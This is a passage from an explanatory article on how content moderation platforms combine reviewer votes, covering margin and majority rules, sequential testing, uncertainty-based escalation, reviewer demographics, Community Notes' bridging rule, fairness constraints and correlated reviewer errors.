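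Some posts can take far more votes than average. At *p* = 0.7, about 7% of posts are tied 3–3 after six votes, and 1.3% are still tied after ten. Under the model, a tied post needs another 3.45 votes on average, the same as a new post. In practice, a 3–3 split probably means that the post is hard to judge, so further votes will be less informative than usual. It seems sensible to stop at six votes and send posts that are still tied to a specialist.

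The formulas use a single accuracy for violating and innocent posts, which Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis name as a limitation, but one can apply them to each kind separately. The lead required to remove a post can also differ from the lead required to keep it. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis mention requiring a lead of three to report an account for money laundering but a lead of one to dismiss the alert. In moderation, that would mean removing a post when flags lead by three and leaving it up as soon as votes to keep lead by one.

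| Rule, in a queue with 5% violations | Votes per post | Recall | Innocent posts removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three, stopping early | 2.2 | 0.78 | 2.8% | 0.60 |
| Majority of five, stopping early | 3.3 | 0.84 | 0.9% | 0.84 |
| Lead of two either way | 2.5 | 0.84 | 1.2% | 0.78 |
| Four flags of five, stopping early | 2.3 | 0.53 | 0.05% | 0.98 |
| Lead of three to remove, one to keep | 1.4 | 0.59 | 0.1% | 0.96 |

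The last rule uses very few votes. If the first reviewer votes to keep a post, the chance that it is a violation drops below 2%, and a flag from a second reviewer would raise it only to 11%. Few platforms would remove a post on that evidence, so there is little reason to ask for a second vote. The rule lowers recall, though, because 30% of violations stay up after a single mistaken vote.

### Wald's test and the complaint about 7–2

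The margin rule is a special case of Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test (1945), which adds up the log-likelihood ratio of the evidence as it arrives and stops when the total crosses an upper or lower limit. If every reviewer has the same known accuracy, each vote adds or subtracts log φ, so a limit on the total is a limit on the lead. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, so a platform that knew its reviewers' accuracy could not improve on the margin rule by changing when it stops. For the same reason, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses the rule from Wald's test to combine repeated AI answers at every step of a very long task.

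In its early days, Amazon's crowd-work marketplace, Mechanical Turk, offered the rule as a standard option for people posting tasks. Users complained that it came without guarantees and that it treated 7–2 and 6–1 results alike, although 6–1 looks more convincing. Amazon eventually removed the option.

If the reviewers' accuracy on the post is known, the complaint is mistaken. A 7–2 split and a 6–1 split both have a lead of five, so they give the same odds, φ⁵, because the extra vote on each side cancels out. But accuracy varies from post to post, and platforms rarely know it in advance. The 7–2 split then suggests a harder post, and so a less trustworthy majority. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis accept this and offer a Bayesian version, which starts from a range of plausible accuracies and updates it with each vote.

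One starting assumption is that reviewers' accuracy on a post could be anywhere from 0 to 1 but averages two thirds. The odds that the majority is right are then its votes plus one to the minority's votes plus one. A 6–1 majority is right 78% of the time, a 7–2 majority 73%, and a 2–0 majority 75%, so 2–0 is more trustworthy than 7–2. These percentages are low because the assumption leaves a one-in-four chance that most reviewers misjudge the post. A platform with better evidence about its reviewers should start from that instead.

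The calculation also holds only if the average accuracy of the available reviewers stays the same while a post is under review, reviewers vote without seeing earlier votes, and their errors are independent. Reviewers need not be equally skilled, because when they are chosen at random, only their average accuracy matters. A platform that sends tied posts to its senior staff breaks the first condition. Its decisions may well improve, but the formulas no longer predict by how much.

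### Tests on real votes

Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis tested the rule on 108 photographs of birds, each with yes-or-no labels from 39 crowd workers. The workers were right 63.6% of the time on average. For each photograph, the researchers drew votes at random from the 39 until the rule stopped, and repeated this 1,000 times.

| Rule | Accuracy | Votes per image |
|---|---|---|
| One vote | 0.637 | 1.00 |
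| Best of three, stopping early | 0.683 | 2.40 |
| Lead of two | 0.708 | 3.41 |
| Best of five, stopping early | 0.708 | 3.86 |
| Best of seven, stopping early | 0.723 | 5.32 |
| Lead of three | 0.739 | 6.50 |
| Lead of four | 0.755 | 10.02 |

Asking for votes until one answer led by two matched best-of-five with 12% fewer votes. The more important finding may be how little extra votes helped. Ten votes per image raised accuracy by only 12 points over one vote, because most workers were wrong on about a third of the images, and on those images more votes make the majority more likely to be wrong. On one image that 36% of workers got right, stopping at a lead of two gave the right answer 24% of the time, while stopping at a lead of six took about 20 votes and gave the right answer 3% of the time.

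A second test used 1,000 money-laundering alerts at a bank, judged by 21 junior and 21 senior investigators. The juniors averaged 74.7% accuracy and the seniors 84.0%, and a senior's vote cost one and a half times as much as a junior's. Under the formulas, reaching 98% accuracy requires a lead of four votes among juniors, which takes 7.9 votes on average, or a lead of three among seniors, which takes 4.35. The seniors are therefore 17% cheaper per alert. A platform choosing between many novices and a few specialists could compare costs in the same way.

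Both tests provide weaker evidence than they appear to. The researchers put each vote back after drawing it, which made the draws independent, so the close match between formula and simulation mainly confirms the algebra. When they made simulated votes copy the previous vote 10% of the time, accuracy with a lead of three was 94.3%, compared with a predicted 96.4%. With 30% copying, it was 88.4%. Copying reduces accuracy because reviewers who share a mistake quickly build up a lead for the wrong decision.

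### What should trigger another vote

The obvious time to ask for another vote is when reviewers disagree, and detecting this needs no model. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025) describes a large labelling project that used this approach. Three people labelled each of 104,450 images, and the project added more, up to nine, wherever agreement was below 70%, which includes any two-to-one split. Images received about 4.2 assignments on average, and 9% never reached agreement. Any platform that uses this approach needs a plan for items that remain unresolved. Some of these disagreements may come from gaps in the policy, which more votes would not fix. Meta audits a sample of reviewers' decisions partly to find such gaps.

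Two reviewers also disagree only when one of them is right. If each independently misses 30% of violations, they will agree to keep 9% of them, and those posts will never reach a third reviewer.

A system can also request another vote when its estimated confidence is low, and that estimate can take into account who voted as well as how they voted. *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (2025) tests a system that keeps requesting votes until its confidence is high enough. On weather-related sentiment labels, it reached 88% accuracy with an average of 6 votes per item, compared with 12 when every item got the same number. The saving was largest when the average number of votes was well above one and well below the full panel, so a team of three has less room to save votes this way.

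A classifier can also flag posts for human review before anyone has voted. Meta sends human reviewers the posts that are hard for its software to judge, such as those with unclear sentiment or complex language. Its cross-check system has also used a ranking model to pick posts for a second review before the company acts on them. Whether this works depends on what a model's uncertainty measures, which two studies from October 2026 examined.

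Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested a commercial model on 142,658 comments that several people had each rated as toxic or not. The model estimates the probability that a comment is toxic, at $0.000025 a comment. Its uncertainty, measured by how close that probability was to one half, had almost no correlation (−0.04) with disagreement among the raters. When used to pick out the quarter of comments with the most disagreement, it scored 0.46 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The model was often confident about sarcastic comments that split the raters.

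Asking the model several narrower questions worked better. Yadav had it judge six kinds of toxicity, such as insult, threat and identity attack, and averaged its uncertainty over the six, which scored 0.75. The score fell to 0.52 on hate-speech comments from a different platform, so each platform would have to check that its questions suit its own disputes.

The results reversed when the aim was to avoid costly mistakes. Yadav set the cost of leaving up a toxic comment at 5, of removing an acceptable one at 1, and of a human review at 0.5, and treated the share of raters who called a comment toxic as the probability that it was. Choosing comments for review by the model's plain uncertainty gave an average cost of 0.504, compared with 0.546 for choosing at random and 0.542 for the six-question measure. If the raters are evenly split, removing the comment has an expected cost of 0.5, the same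 as a review, so a review gains nothing. Reviews help most when one in six raters calls the comment toxic, because leaving it up and removing it then both have an expected cost of 0.83.

The plain measure succeeded partly by luck, because the model overstated toxicity so much that a probability of one half corresponded to about 24% of raters objecting, which is near one in six. Yadav therefore advises platforms with well-calibrated probabilities to calculate the expected cost of the automatic decision for each post and review the posts where it is highest. This is the same cost calculation used earlier to choose the number of flags.

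The other study, *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026), used disagreement among AI agents. The researchers gave five copies of one model different priorities: preventing harm, context, community norms, free expression and the law. Each copy judged 1,000 items from a hate-speech collection and explained its decision. The researchers measured how similar the five explanations were and counted four or more matching votes as agreement. They then compared the results with how much human annotators had disagreed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

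| Agents' votes | Agents' explanations | Items | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Different | 197 | 0.34 |
| Agree | Similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| Split | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
| Split | Similar | 127 | 0.81 |

Human disagreement was highest where the agents gave similar reasons but reached different decisions. The method, which uses both votes and explanations, scored 0.72 at finding the quarter of items with the most human disagreement, compared with 0.66 for the votes alone and 0.61 for one agent's stated confidence. When all five agents had the same instructions, the method did no better than a simpler measure of how much their explanations differed.

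The agents split three to two on 762 of the 1,000 items, so a platform that sent every split to a person would save little work. Agents with opposing instructions will disagree often, whatever the post says. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found a similar link without assigning roles. Different AI models disagreed with each other much more on texts that divided human coders.

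Both October studies predict disagreement among annotators. Disagreement is a reason to involve a person, but it does not prove that the automatic decision was wrong. It is the right trigger for human review if a platform wants people to settle contested values. If the platform wants fewer harmful mistakes per hour of work, the expected harm from a wrong decision is a better trigger. Neither study had professional moderators review the selected posts, so it is unknown how much such review would improve decisions.

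### More votes per post or more posts

When the number of votes is limited, each extra vote on one post leaves fewer for other posts. For some purposes, it is better to collect one vote each on more posts. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, consider someone who has a fixed budget of labels and wants to find out which of two classifiers is more accurate. They prove that, for a large enough budget, one label per item gives the best chance of picking the more accurate one, provided each label is more likely right than wrong. They also checked nearly five billion combinations of smaller budgets and other settings by computer and found no exception.

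Wrong labels shrink the measured gap between the classifiers on average, whichever one is better, but they rarely reverse it. If each label is right 70% of the time, taking a majority of three makes the expected gap 1.42 times as large as it would be with one label per item. Spending the same labels on three times as many items instead reduces the random error in the gap by a factor of √3, or 1.73. Using three labels per item can never enlarge the gap by more than 1.5 times, so labeling more items once is always the better use of the labels here.

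The theorem can fail if labelling errors systematically favour the worse classifier, or if unlabelled items are expensive to obtain. The first could easily happen in moderation. If reviewers and one of the classifiers miss the same coded slur, single labels will count that classifier's misses as correct. The theorem also assumes that each item has one right answer. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied evaluations that take human disagreement into account, and found that the smallest budgets that gave reliable results almost always had more than ten ratings per item.

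For training data, whether to collect repeated labels depends on the classifier, the reviewers' accuracy and the budget. Lin and colleagues simulated workers who were right 55% of the time on twelve real datasets, and repeated labels produced a better classifier on only five. In further simulations, simple classifiers that draw a straight boundary did best with one label per item, since scattered errors barely move the boundary. More flexible classifiers, such as decision trees, gained from repetition because they tend to memorise wrong labels. With workers who were right 75% of the time, repeated labels were better for decision trees until the budget reached about 60,000 labels, after which single labels were better. Dorner and Hardt cite later work that found single labels better for fine-tuning modern language models under realistic error rates.

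AI labels have changed this choice too. In *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026), hate-speech classifiers trained on a large language model's labels plus 200 to 800 human labels beat the best classifier trained without human labels. At small budgets, adding the AI labels mattered much more than choosing which posts people should label. One compromise is to repeat labels only on a sample, as *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) did with German TikTok content. In its main round, 950 items got three votes each, enough to measure agreement, and 3,800 got one.

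None of this settles what to do with a particular post. A classifier comparison or a training set can still be useful with some wrong labels because errors on different posts partly cancel out. But a correct decision on someone else's post doesn't help a user whose harmless post was removed.

The trade-off still exists in enforcement, because unreviewed posts usually stay up. Suppose the example's reviewers can cast 3,000 votes on a queue of 3,000 posts, 150 of them violations. One vote on each post catches 105 violations and removes 285 innocent posts. Three votes on each of 1,000 randomly chosen posts catch 39 violations and remove 27 innocent posts. If the platform instead removes a post once flags lead by three and keeps it once votes to keep lead by one, the same 3,000 votes cover about 2,200 posts, catch 66 violations and remove about 3 innocent posts. Asking for votes only when needed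 therefore covers more of the queue and removes fewer innocent posts than using fixed teams of three, though single votes still catch the most violations.

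## The case for choosing whose judgements count

People who hold the fifth view think many split votes occur because reviewers have different standards for what should stay online, whereas thresholds, reviewer weights and margin rules all treat a split as a sign that somebody made a mistake. If the fifth view is right, a platform largely decides what happens to a contested post when it picks the reviewers.

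Moderators who work together often disagree. *The Gray Area* covers five years of public moderation logs from 24 Reddit communities, with 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content. It classes about one in seven of these decisions (13.54%) as disputed, meaning that at least two moderators made opposite decisions on the same comment. Each disputed comment involves at least two decisions, so at most about 8% of comments can have been disputed.

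Many of these disputes were between a bot and a person. Typically, a bot removed a comment because of a keyword, such as "europoor", and a person restored it, which was a correction rather than a disagreement over standards. The paper's two counts of such cases are hard to reconcile. In one, 54% of the disputed actions came from cases with only human moderators. In the other, a bot acted first and a person last in 87% of disputes, and people acted both first and last in only 8%. Disputes among people therefore account for somewhere between 1% and 7% of all actions.

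Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases but only 5% of undisputed ones, while moderators rarely disagreed over rules about formatting or links. Moderators who reversed a colleague's decision had on average 51 days' more experience in the role than that colleague, which could reflect better judgement or just higher rank. The communities had volunteered to publish their logs, and most were political or controversial. Most comments drew only one action, so the logs can't show how often a second moderator would have disagreed.

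If reviewers' standards differ, adding reviewers makes the more common standard more likely to win, which is not the effect Condorcet described. Suppose 40% of a platform's reviewers would remove a particular joke and 60% would keep it. The more reviewers vote, the less often a majority removes it. The jury theorem's table shows the same pattern for reviewers who are usually wrong, but in this case no reviewer is wrong.

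### Changing who is on the team

Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, tested how much the make-up of a team matters. In their data, 16,221 crowd workers in the United States gave 501,540 ratings to 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. The workers rated each comment's toxicity from 0 to 4, then said whether it should be allowed or removed, or that it depended on the context. About 15% of the answers were for removal.

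Groups differed in how often they wanted the same comments removed. Women asked for removal more often than men (33% against 30%), and lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) respondents slightly more often than others (33% against 31%). Asian respondents asked for it most often (39%), followed by Black (35%) and Hispanic (33%) respondents, all more often than White respondents. These estimates exclude the 54% of comments on which all raters gave the same yes-or-no answer about removal.

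Women rated the comments as slightly less toxic than men did but wanted more of them removed, and the same was true of Asian respondents compared with White ones. This is the best evidence that these are differences of standard, not of attention or skill.

Chen and Lee then simulated moderation. In each of 2,000 runs, they drew a pool of 20 respondents with a chosen mix, such as 90% men. For each comment that anyone in the pool had rated, they picked one of those raters at random and applied that person's recorded decision. They averaged each group's own toxicity ratings over the comments that stayed up, and measured the group's protection as the percentage by which that average fell from its level before moderation.

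As men went from 10% to 90% of the pool, women's protection fell from 22.5% to 12%. The difference between more realistic pools was smaller. In a pool matched to a survey of Reddit moderators, 76% of whom were men, protection was 15.0% for men and 12.1% for women. In a pool matched to the US population, it was 14.9% for men and 17.5% for women. Black users had the lowest protection of any racial group in every realistic pool, including the one matched to the population, at 10.6% to 13.5%. LGB users had 9.3% to 11.4%, compared with 14% to 18% for everyone else. A group that makes up 6% of the population supplies few of the deciding reviewers even when the pool represents it proportionally.

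"Protection" overstates what this measure captures. It records whether the pool removes comments that a group dislikes, even if they broke no rule. It also gives little weight to lost speech, because a removal lowers a group's score only if that group found the comment less toxic than average.

### From one reviewer to a majority of twenty

Chen and Lee repeated the simulation with seven decision rules. The table shows how much the gap in protection between two groups changed, in percentage points, as the first group went from 10% to 90% of the pool. With one reviewer, for example, women were 3.7 points less protected than men when women made up 10% of the pool and 8.3 points more protected when they made up 90%, a change of 12.0 points.

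| Rule | Women and men | LGB and other users | Black and White users | Asian and White users | Hispanic and White users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 12.0 | 10.7 | 11.4 | 15.4 | 13.9 |
| Majority of 3 | 11.5 | 9.6 | 11.0 | 16.6 | 14.7 |
| Majority of 5 | 11.1 | 8.9 | 10.5 | 17.1 | 15.0 |
| Four flags of 5 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 11.4 | 8.8 |
| One flag of 5 | 33.0 | 32.4 | 32.1 | 25.3 | 25.7 |
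| Majority of 10 | 8.7 | 6.2 | 7.9 | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Majority of 20 | 9.3 | 6.5 | 8.4 | 17.1 | 14.7 |

Replacing one reviewer with a majority vote of three or five hardly changed the swing, and even a majority vote of twenty reduced it only for some groups. The threshold mattered far more than the number of votes. Acting when one reviewer in five raised a flag roughly doubled or tripled the swing, while requiring four flags out of five cut it sharply.

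A strict threshold such as four of five narrows the gap between teams mainly by removing very little, so the narrower gap is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose each reviewer in one group has a 20% chance of voting to remove a certain comment, and each reviewer in another group has a 10% chance. Under the one-yes rule, a team of five from the first group removes it 67% of the time and a team from the second 41%, a gap of 26 points. If removal takes four votes, the figures are 0.7% and 0.05%. The gap is now under one point, but the first team is about 15 times as likely to remove the comment.

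Under every voting rule, giving a group more places in the reviewer pool shifted protection towards it, but LGB and Black users were still less protected in all four realistic pools. When five reviewers decided by majority vote, LGB users were as well protected as other users only when they filled about 70% of the places, and Black users were as well protected as White users at about 60%.

The results for rules with several reviewers rest partly on predicted votes. Each comment had only about five ratings, so Chen and Lee trained a model to predict how every other respondent would have voted, and used real votes where they had them. On real votes held back for testing, their model scored 0.84 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, while a model that saw only the text scored 0.74. Their model also matched each group's overall removal rate to within about a point. On the most toxic comments,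 though, it initially reproduced only about half of the real gaps between groups, and 69% to 81% after a correction, so the true swings may be somewhat larger than those in the table. The figures for the smaller groups are also less certain, since Hispanic respondents had rated only 12% of the comments and Asian respondents 27%.

Agreement between respondents was very low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.14. The measure is

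α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is how often two votes on the same comment differ and *D*ₑ is how often two votes would differ by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Unlike Cohen's kappa, it works with any number of raters and with missing votes. When 15.4% of votes are for removal, two votes picked at random differ 2 × 0.154 × 0.846, or 26%, of the time. An alpha of 0.14 means that two people who read the same comment still differed about 22% of the time.

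That is a lot of disagreement, but alpha cannot show where it comes from. Careless crowd workers would lower alpha just as different standards would, and the collection deliberately included many contested comments. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work that tried to remove the disagreement caused by carelessness. Even then, on average, more than a third of annotators disagreed with any decision to call a comment toxic.

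### Jury learning

Gordon and colleagues propose that whoever builds a moderation classifier should state openly whose judgements it copies. Their method, jury learning, works on the same collection of ratings that Chen and Lee used:

1. **Predict each person's vote.** A model learns how each annotator in the collection would rate a new comment. It combines a language model, which reads the comment, with the kind of system that streaming services use to guess what a viewer will like.
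2. **Specify the jury.** The person in charge fills twelve seats by characteristics such as gender, race or politics. The mix can depend on the post, with more women when it concerns women's rights, for example.
3. **Draw many juries.** The system picks 100 juries at random that fit the description and averages the predicted ratings within each.
4. **Take the typical verdict.** The median of those 100 averages decides. On the 0-to-4 scale, 1 or more counts as toxic.

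If 85 of the 100 juries average 1 or more, the verdict is "toxic", and the system reports that 15 juries would have reached the opposite verdict. It can also search for the smallest change of seats that would reverse the verdict. This is a way to build a classifier rather than run a live team, because no juror reads the post.

The predictions were much closer to individual annotators' ratings than those of an ordinary classifier trained on combined labels. The average error was 0.61 points compared with 0.90, and for Black annotators it fell from 1.12 to 0.65. When the model was given only each person's demographic groups, the error was 0.81. Information about gender, race and politics therefore reduced the error by 0.09, and adding each person's ratings of other comments reduced it by a further 0.20. A platform that chooses reviewers by demographic group alone would miss most of what makes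 them differ.

Gordon and colleagues also asked volunteer moderators from Reddit and Discord to design juries for an imaginary platform. In the 16 usable juries, the share of non-White jurors was 2.9 times that in the original pool of annotators, which was 74% White. On average, these juries changed 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions, mostly on contested comments. Some of those changes probably had nothing to do with who was on the jury. When Gordon and colleagues used both models to predict the average rating of ten actual annotators, the jury model's error was 0.27 and the ordinary classifier's was 0.41, so the two would sometimes disagree even if the jury mirrored the original pool.

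### Twitter's comparison

Twitter, now X, gained almost nothing from modelling individual reviewers on its own data. In *Can we get smarter than majority vote?*, Shin and Schoenauer Sebag (2022) trained classifiers to find "marginally abusive" tweets, using about 380,000 tweets with a median of five labels each. Some classifiers learned from majority labels, some learned from labels estimated by the Dawid–Skene model, and others learned to predict each reviewer's vote separately and then averaged the predictions.

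Shin and Schoenauer Sebag scored each classifier by the area under its precision–recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and has a maximum of 1. Majority labels scored 0.685, Dawid–Skene labels 0.686, and the two models of individual reviewers 0.682 and 0.676. Repeated training runs showed no significant difference. They add that they had plenty of data, since using 80% of it gave similar results, and that individual votes might help more when labels are scarce.

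Their test could not have shown the benefit of a better model of minority views, however, because they scored against majority votes. A classifier that learned to recognise a slur known to one reviewer in five would have been marked wrong for flagging it. Chen and Lee's vote-predicting model did far better than a text-only one because they tested it on individual people's votes. Modelling individuals is useful when a platform cares about individual answers, but unnecessary if the platform has already decided that the majority is right.

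### Requiring agreement across viewpoints

Another approach keeps the same reviewers but changes what counts as agreement. On X's Community Notes, users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. X originally displayed a note if a high enough share of its ratings were favourable. In 2022 it switched to a "bridging" rule, which favours notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful.

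Suppose the same 20 people rate two notes, and 14 of them lean one way politically while six lean the other. All 14 rate the first note helpful, but none of the six do. Ten of the 14 and four of the six rate the second note helpful. Both notes have 70% support, so a rule that counts votes treats them alike, but only the second has support from both sides.

The bridging rule predicts each rating, scored 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful", as

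predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ.

Here μ is a general average, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater usually is, and *i*ₙ is how helpful the note is. The last term is the product of the rater's and the note's positions on a scale of viewpoints, so it is positive when the two are on the same side. X fits these numbers to the ratings with a penalty for large values, and the penalty on *i*ₙ is five times as heavy as the penalty on the positions. The last term therefore absorbs any support that can be explained by viewpoint, and only the rest raises *i*ₙ. A note needs an *i*ₙ of at least 0.40 to appear, and must also meet other conditions.

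Nobody has to declare a political affiliation. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that the rule learns viewpoints from whatever best accounts for the differences in how people vote.

That takes far more votes than a small team can give. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that the penalty has the same effect as adding about nine imaginary ratings of zero to every note. If a note has *k* ratings, and *r̄* is their average after subtracting what the raters' generosity and viewpoint would predict, then

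*i*ₙ = *r̄* × *k* / (*k* + 8.97).

To reach 0.40, a note with three ratings would need an *r̄* of 1.60, and one with five would need 1.12, but the highest possible rating is 1. With seven ratings it would need 0.91, which is close to unanimous approval from people who normally find nothing helpful. With 57 ratings, the median for the published notes Laprevotte studied, 0.46 is enough. X published 91,670 of the 857,256 notes in that sample.

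Raters also need a history. X's procedure ignores anyone with fewer than ten ratings. The original algorithm, described in *Birdwatch* (2022), used data in which notes had received 18 ratings on average and raters had given 38. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out that the penalty also pulls people with few ratings towards zero, so a strongly partisan newcomer can look like a moderate.

The evidence that bridging chooses better notes is suggestive at most. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared the months before and after the switch to bridging. Ratings became less sharply divided into two camps, although the share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%. Ten outside evaluators scored a sample of 80 notes from each period. The later notes averaged 28.8 and the earlier ones 15.5,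 but with samples this small the difference could easily be due to chance. Fewer notes received a verdict under the new rule. Other things on the platform also changed in those months, so the comparison cannot show what the rule caused.

A small team can apply the principle if the platform already knows its reviewers' leanings, perhaps from hundreds of posts they have all judged. Suppose a team has two reviewers from each of two political camps and removes any post that gets at least two flags. A harmless joke about a politician offends one camp, whose members each flag it 60% of the time, while members of the other camp each flag it 5% of the time. The team removes the joke 41% of the time, but only 8% of the time if the two flags must come from different camps. This requirement also lowers recall from 92% to 83% for real violations that each reviewer flags 70% of the time. Thebault-Spieker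 and colleagues have tried politically mixed teams on real posts.

Requiring both sides to agree also gives each side a veto. Laprevotte estimates that, under X's current rule, a single established account could suppress 24% of the notes it targeted. In moderation, a side that sympathised with a kind of abuse could keep it online.

### Whether policy should set the standard

An obvious objection is that reviewers should apply the platform's written policy rather than their own standards. Chen and Lee acknowledge that professional moderators may judge differently from their respondents, who had no policy to follow. Training and clear definitions might remove much of the difference between groups. If reviewers still split along group lines, the platform could rewrite the rule.

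A policy settles only some posts. The Reddit moderators had written rules and seldom argued about formatting, but they often argued about trolling, which depends on what the author meant. Somebody also has to write the policy and label the reference posts, so whose judgement counts matters there too. This argument seems right, but it suggests starting with the policy team. A platform that varied its reviewers and left the rule vague would give users different outcomes depending on who was on shift. Gordon and colleagues also warn that a platform could use its juries to avoid taking a position.

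Sorting reviewers by identity carries risks. A platform that wants gay jurors has to know who is gay, and that information could leak. Whoever chooses the jurors can also rig the result by leaving out the people a post attacks or by picking bigots. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge both risks and suggest publishing the make-up of each jury and letting affected people challenge it, much as lawyers in American courts can object when the other side excludes jurors on improper grounds. They also advise warning annotators that others might recover their details, and they model individuals so that no one person represents a whole group. Learning viewpoints from votes, as X does, avoids intrusive questions but still gives the platform an estimate of each reviewer's leanings.

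### Fairness constraints

Some researchers keep the same reviewers and correct the combined result. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, base the correction on which group a post concerns, so they need no personal data about reviewers. They use demographic parity, which requires the share of posts flagged to be nearly the same whether or not the posts mention a particular group.

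Majority vote can make a shared bias worse. If each reviewer flags 60% of the posts that mention a group and 40% of other posts, the gap is 20 points for one reviewer, 30 for a majority of three and 37 for a majority of five. When flags are rarer, majority vote shrinks the gap in points but increases the ratio. Flag rates of 20% and 10% become 10.4% and 2.8% under a majority of three, so posts that mention the group go from twice to nearly four times as likely to be removed.

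FairCrowd starts from an estimated probability that each post is a violation, then moves the cut-off in opposite directions for posts that mention the group and posts that don't. If both kinds are equally common, the cut-offs might be 0.6 for posts that mention the group and 0.4 for the rest, with the shift just large enough to bring the gap below a chosen limit. With three reviewers there are only four possible vote counts, so often no cut-off meets the limit exactly. FairCrowd then uses a weighted coin toss to decide posts exactly at the cut-off. That is fine for training data, but hard to defend to a user whose post was removed by a coin toss.

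Singer and colleagues tested FairCrowd on several datasets, including 5,000 online comments with a median of four toxicity labels each. FairCrowd lost less accuracy than an earlier correction method, especially when the permitted gap was small. On the online comments, corrected majority vote did better than more elaborate ways of combining labels, probably because the annotators were reliable and each had labelled few comments.

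Equal removal rates are a doubtful goal for moderation, however. If people write more abuse about one group than about others, a platform can equalise the rates only by leaving up some of that abuse or by removing more harmless posts about everyone else. The method also does nothing for the LGB and Black users in Chen and Lee's simulations. They disagreed with reviewers about which comments were bad enough to remove, and balancing removal rates can achieve parity without removing any of the comments they wanted taken down.

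## Do reviewers make their mistakes independently?

Regardless of who is on the team, nearly all the gains from extra votes calculated so far depend on the assumption that reviewers make mistakes independently. Real reviewers often don't, because whatever misled the first reviewer is usually still there when the second one opens the post.

Vague policy wording is one cause of shared mistakes. If a rule bans "dehumanising" language without defining it, several reviewers may misread it in the same way. Missing context has a similar effect, and may have had it in the abortion cases. People also invent coded slurs to get past moderation, and a code that fools one reviewer will probably fool others.

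Reviewers with similar backgrounds may also share biases. In the election study by Wang and colleagues, 34 crowd workers labelled a sample of 1,000 posts. Workers further to the right labelled posts as hate speech more often, and as speculation slightly less often, than workers further to the left. The differences were small, and only six workers described themselves as conservative, but a team drawn from one side would share any bias that side has.

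Reviewers can also influence each other directly. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis require blind voting for their formulas, because visible votes can start a cascade in which later reviewers follow earlier ones. Suppose three reviewers are each right 70% of the time, and the second and third copy the first reviewer's vote half the time. Each is still right 70% of the time, but their majority is right only 72% of the time, compared with 78% if they vote independently.

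### Easy posts and hard posts

Reviewers can vote in isolation and still make correlated errors, because some posts are harder than others. Suppose reviewers vote independently on any one post and are right 95% of the time on the easy half of the posts and 45% of the time on the hard half, for an average of 70%.

| Votes per post | Easy half | Hard half | All posts | All posts, if every post were equally hard |
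|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.450 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.993 | 0.425 | 0.709 | 0.784 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.407 | 0.703 | 0.837 |
| 7 | 1.000 | 0.392 | 0.696 | 0.874 |
| Very many | 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 1 |

Using three votes instead of one raises accuracy by less than one percentage point. Five votes are less accurate than three, and seven are less accurate than one. Adding two reviewers to the first takes 20 hours per thousand posts and prevents a net nine wrong decisions, compared with 84 if reviewers made their mistakes independently. With a very large number of reviewers, the majority is right on every easy post and wrong on every hard one.

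In this example, reviewers don't make their mistakes independently. They make 11 of every 12 mistakes on hard posts, so if the first reviewer is wrong, the second is wrong 51% of the time, compared with 30% overall.

Now suppose the accuracies are 85% and 55%. The average is still 70%, but three votes give 75.7%, five give 78.3%, and a very large crowd gets nearly every post right. Average accuracy therefore does not show whether extra votes will help. That depends on accuracy on the hard posts, especially whether it is above one half. To check this, a platform can score reviewers against reference labels separately for each kind of post, such as coded slurs, jokes and quoted abuse.

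### The theory of correlated votes

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes independent voters, and economists have worked out how far its conclusion holds without that assumption. Ladha (1991), *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes*, is an early paper on the problem. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, summarises Ladha's later results, which show that the theorem still holds if the average correlation between voters is below a limit that falls as the group grows.

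Let *c* be the correlation between two reviewers being right. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. Kaniovski gives a formula for the accuracy of a majority when all reviewers have the same accuracy *p* and every pair has the same correlation. For three reviewers, their advantage over a single one simplifies to

*p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1) × (1 − 3*c*).

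The first part of the formula is the advantage of three independent reviewers over one, and the second is the share of that advantage that remains when their mistakes are correlated. A correlation of 0.1 removes 30% of the advantage, and a correlation of one third removes all of it, regardless of the reviewers' skill. In the hard-post example, accuracy on every post is 0.25 above or below the average, so the correlation is 0.25² / (0.7 × 0.3), or 0.298. The formula then gives 0.709, as in the table.

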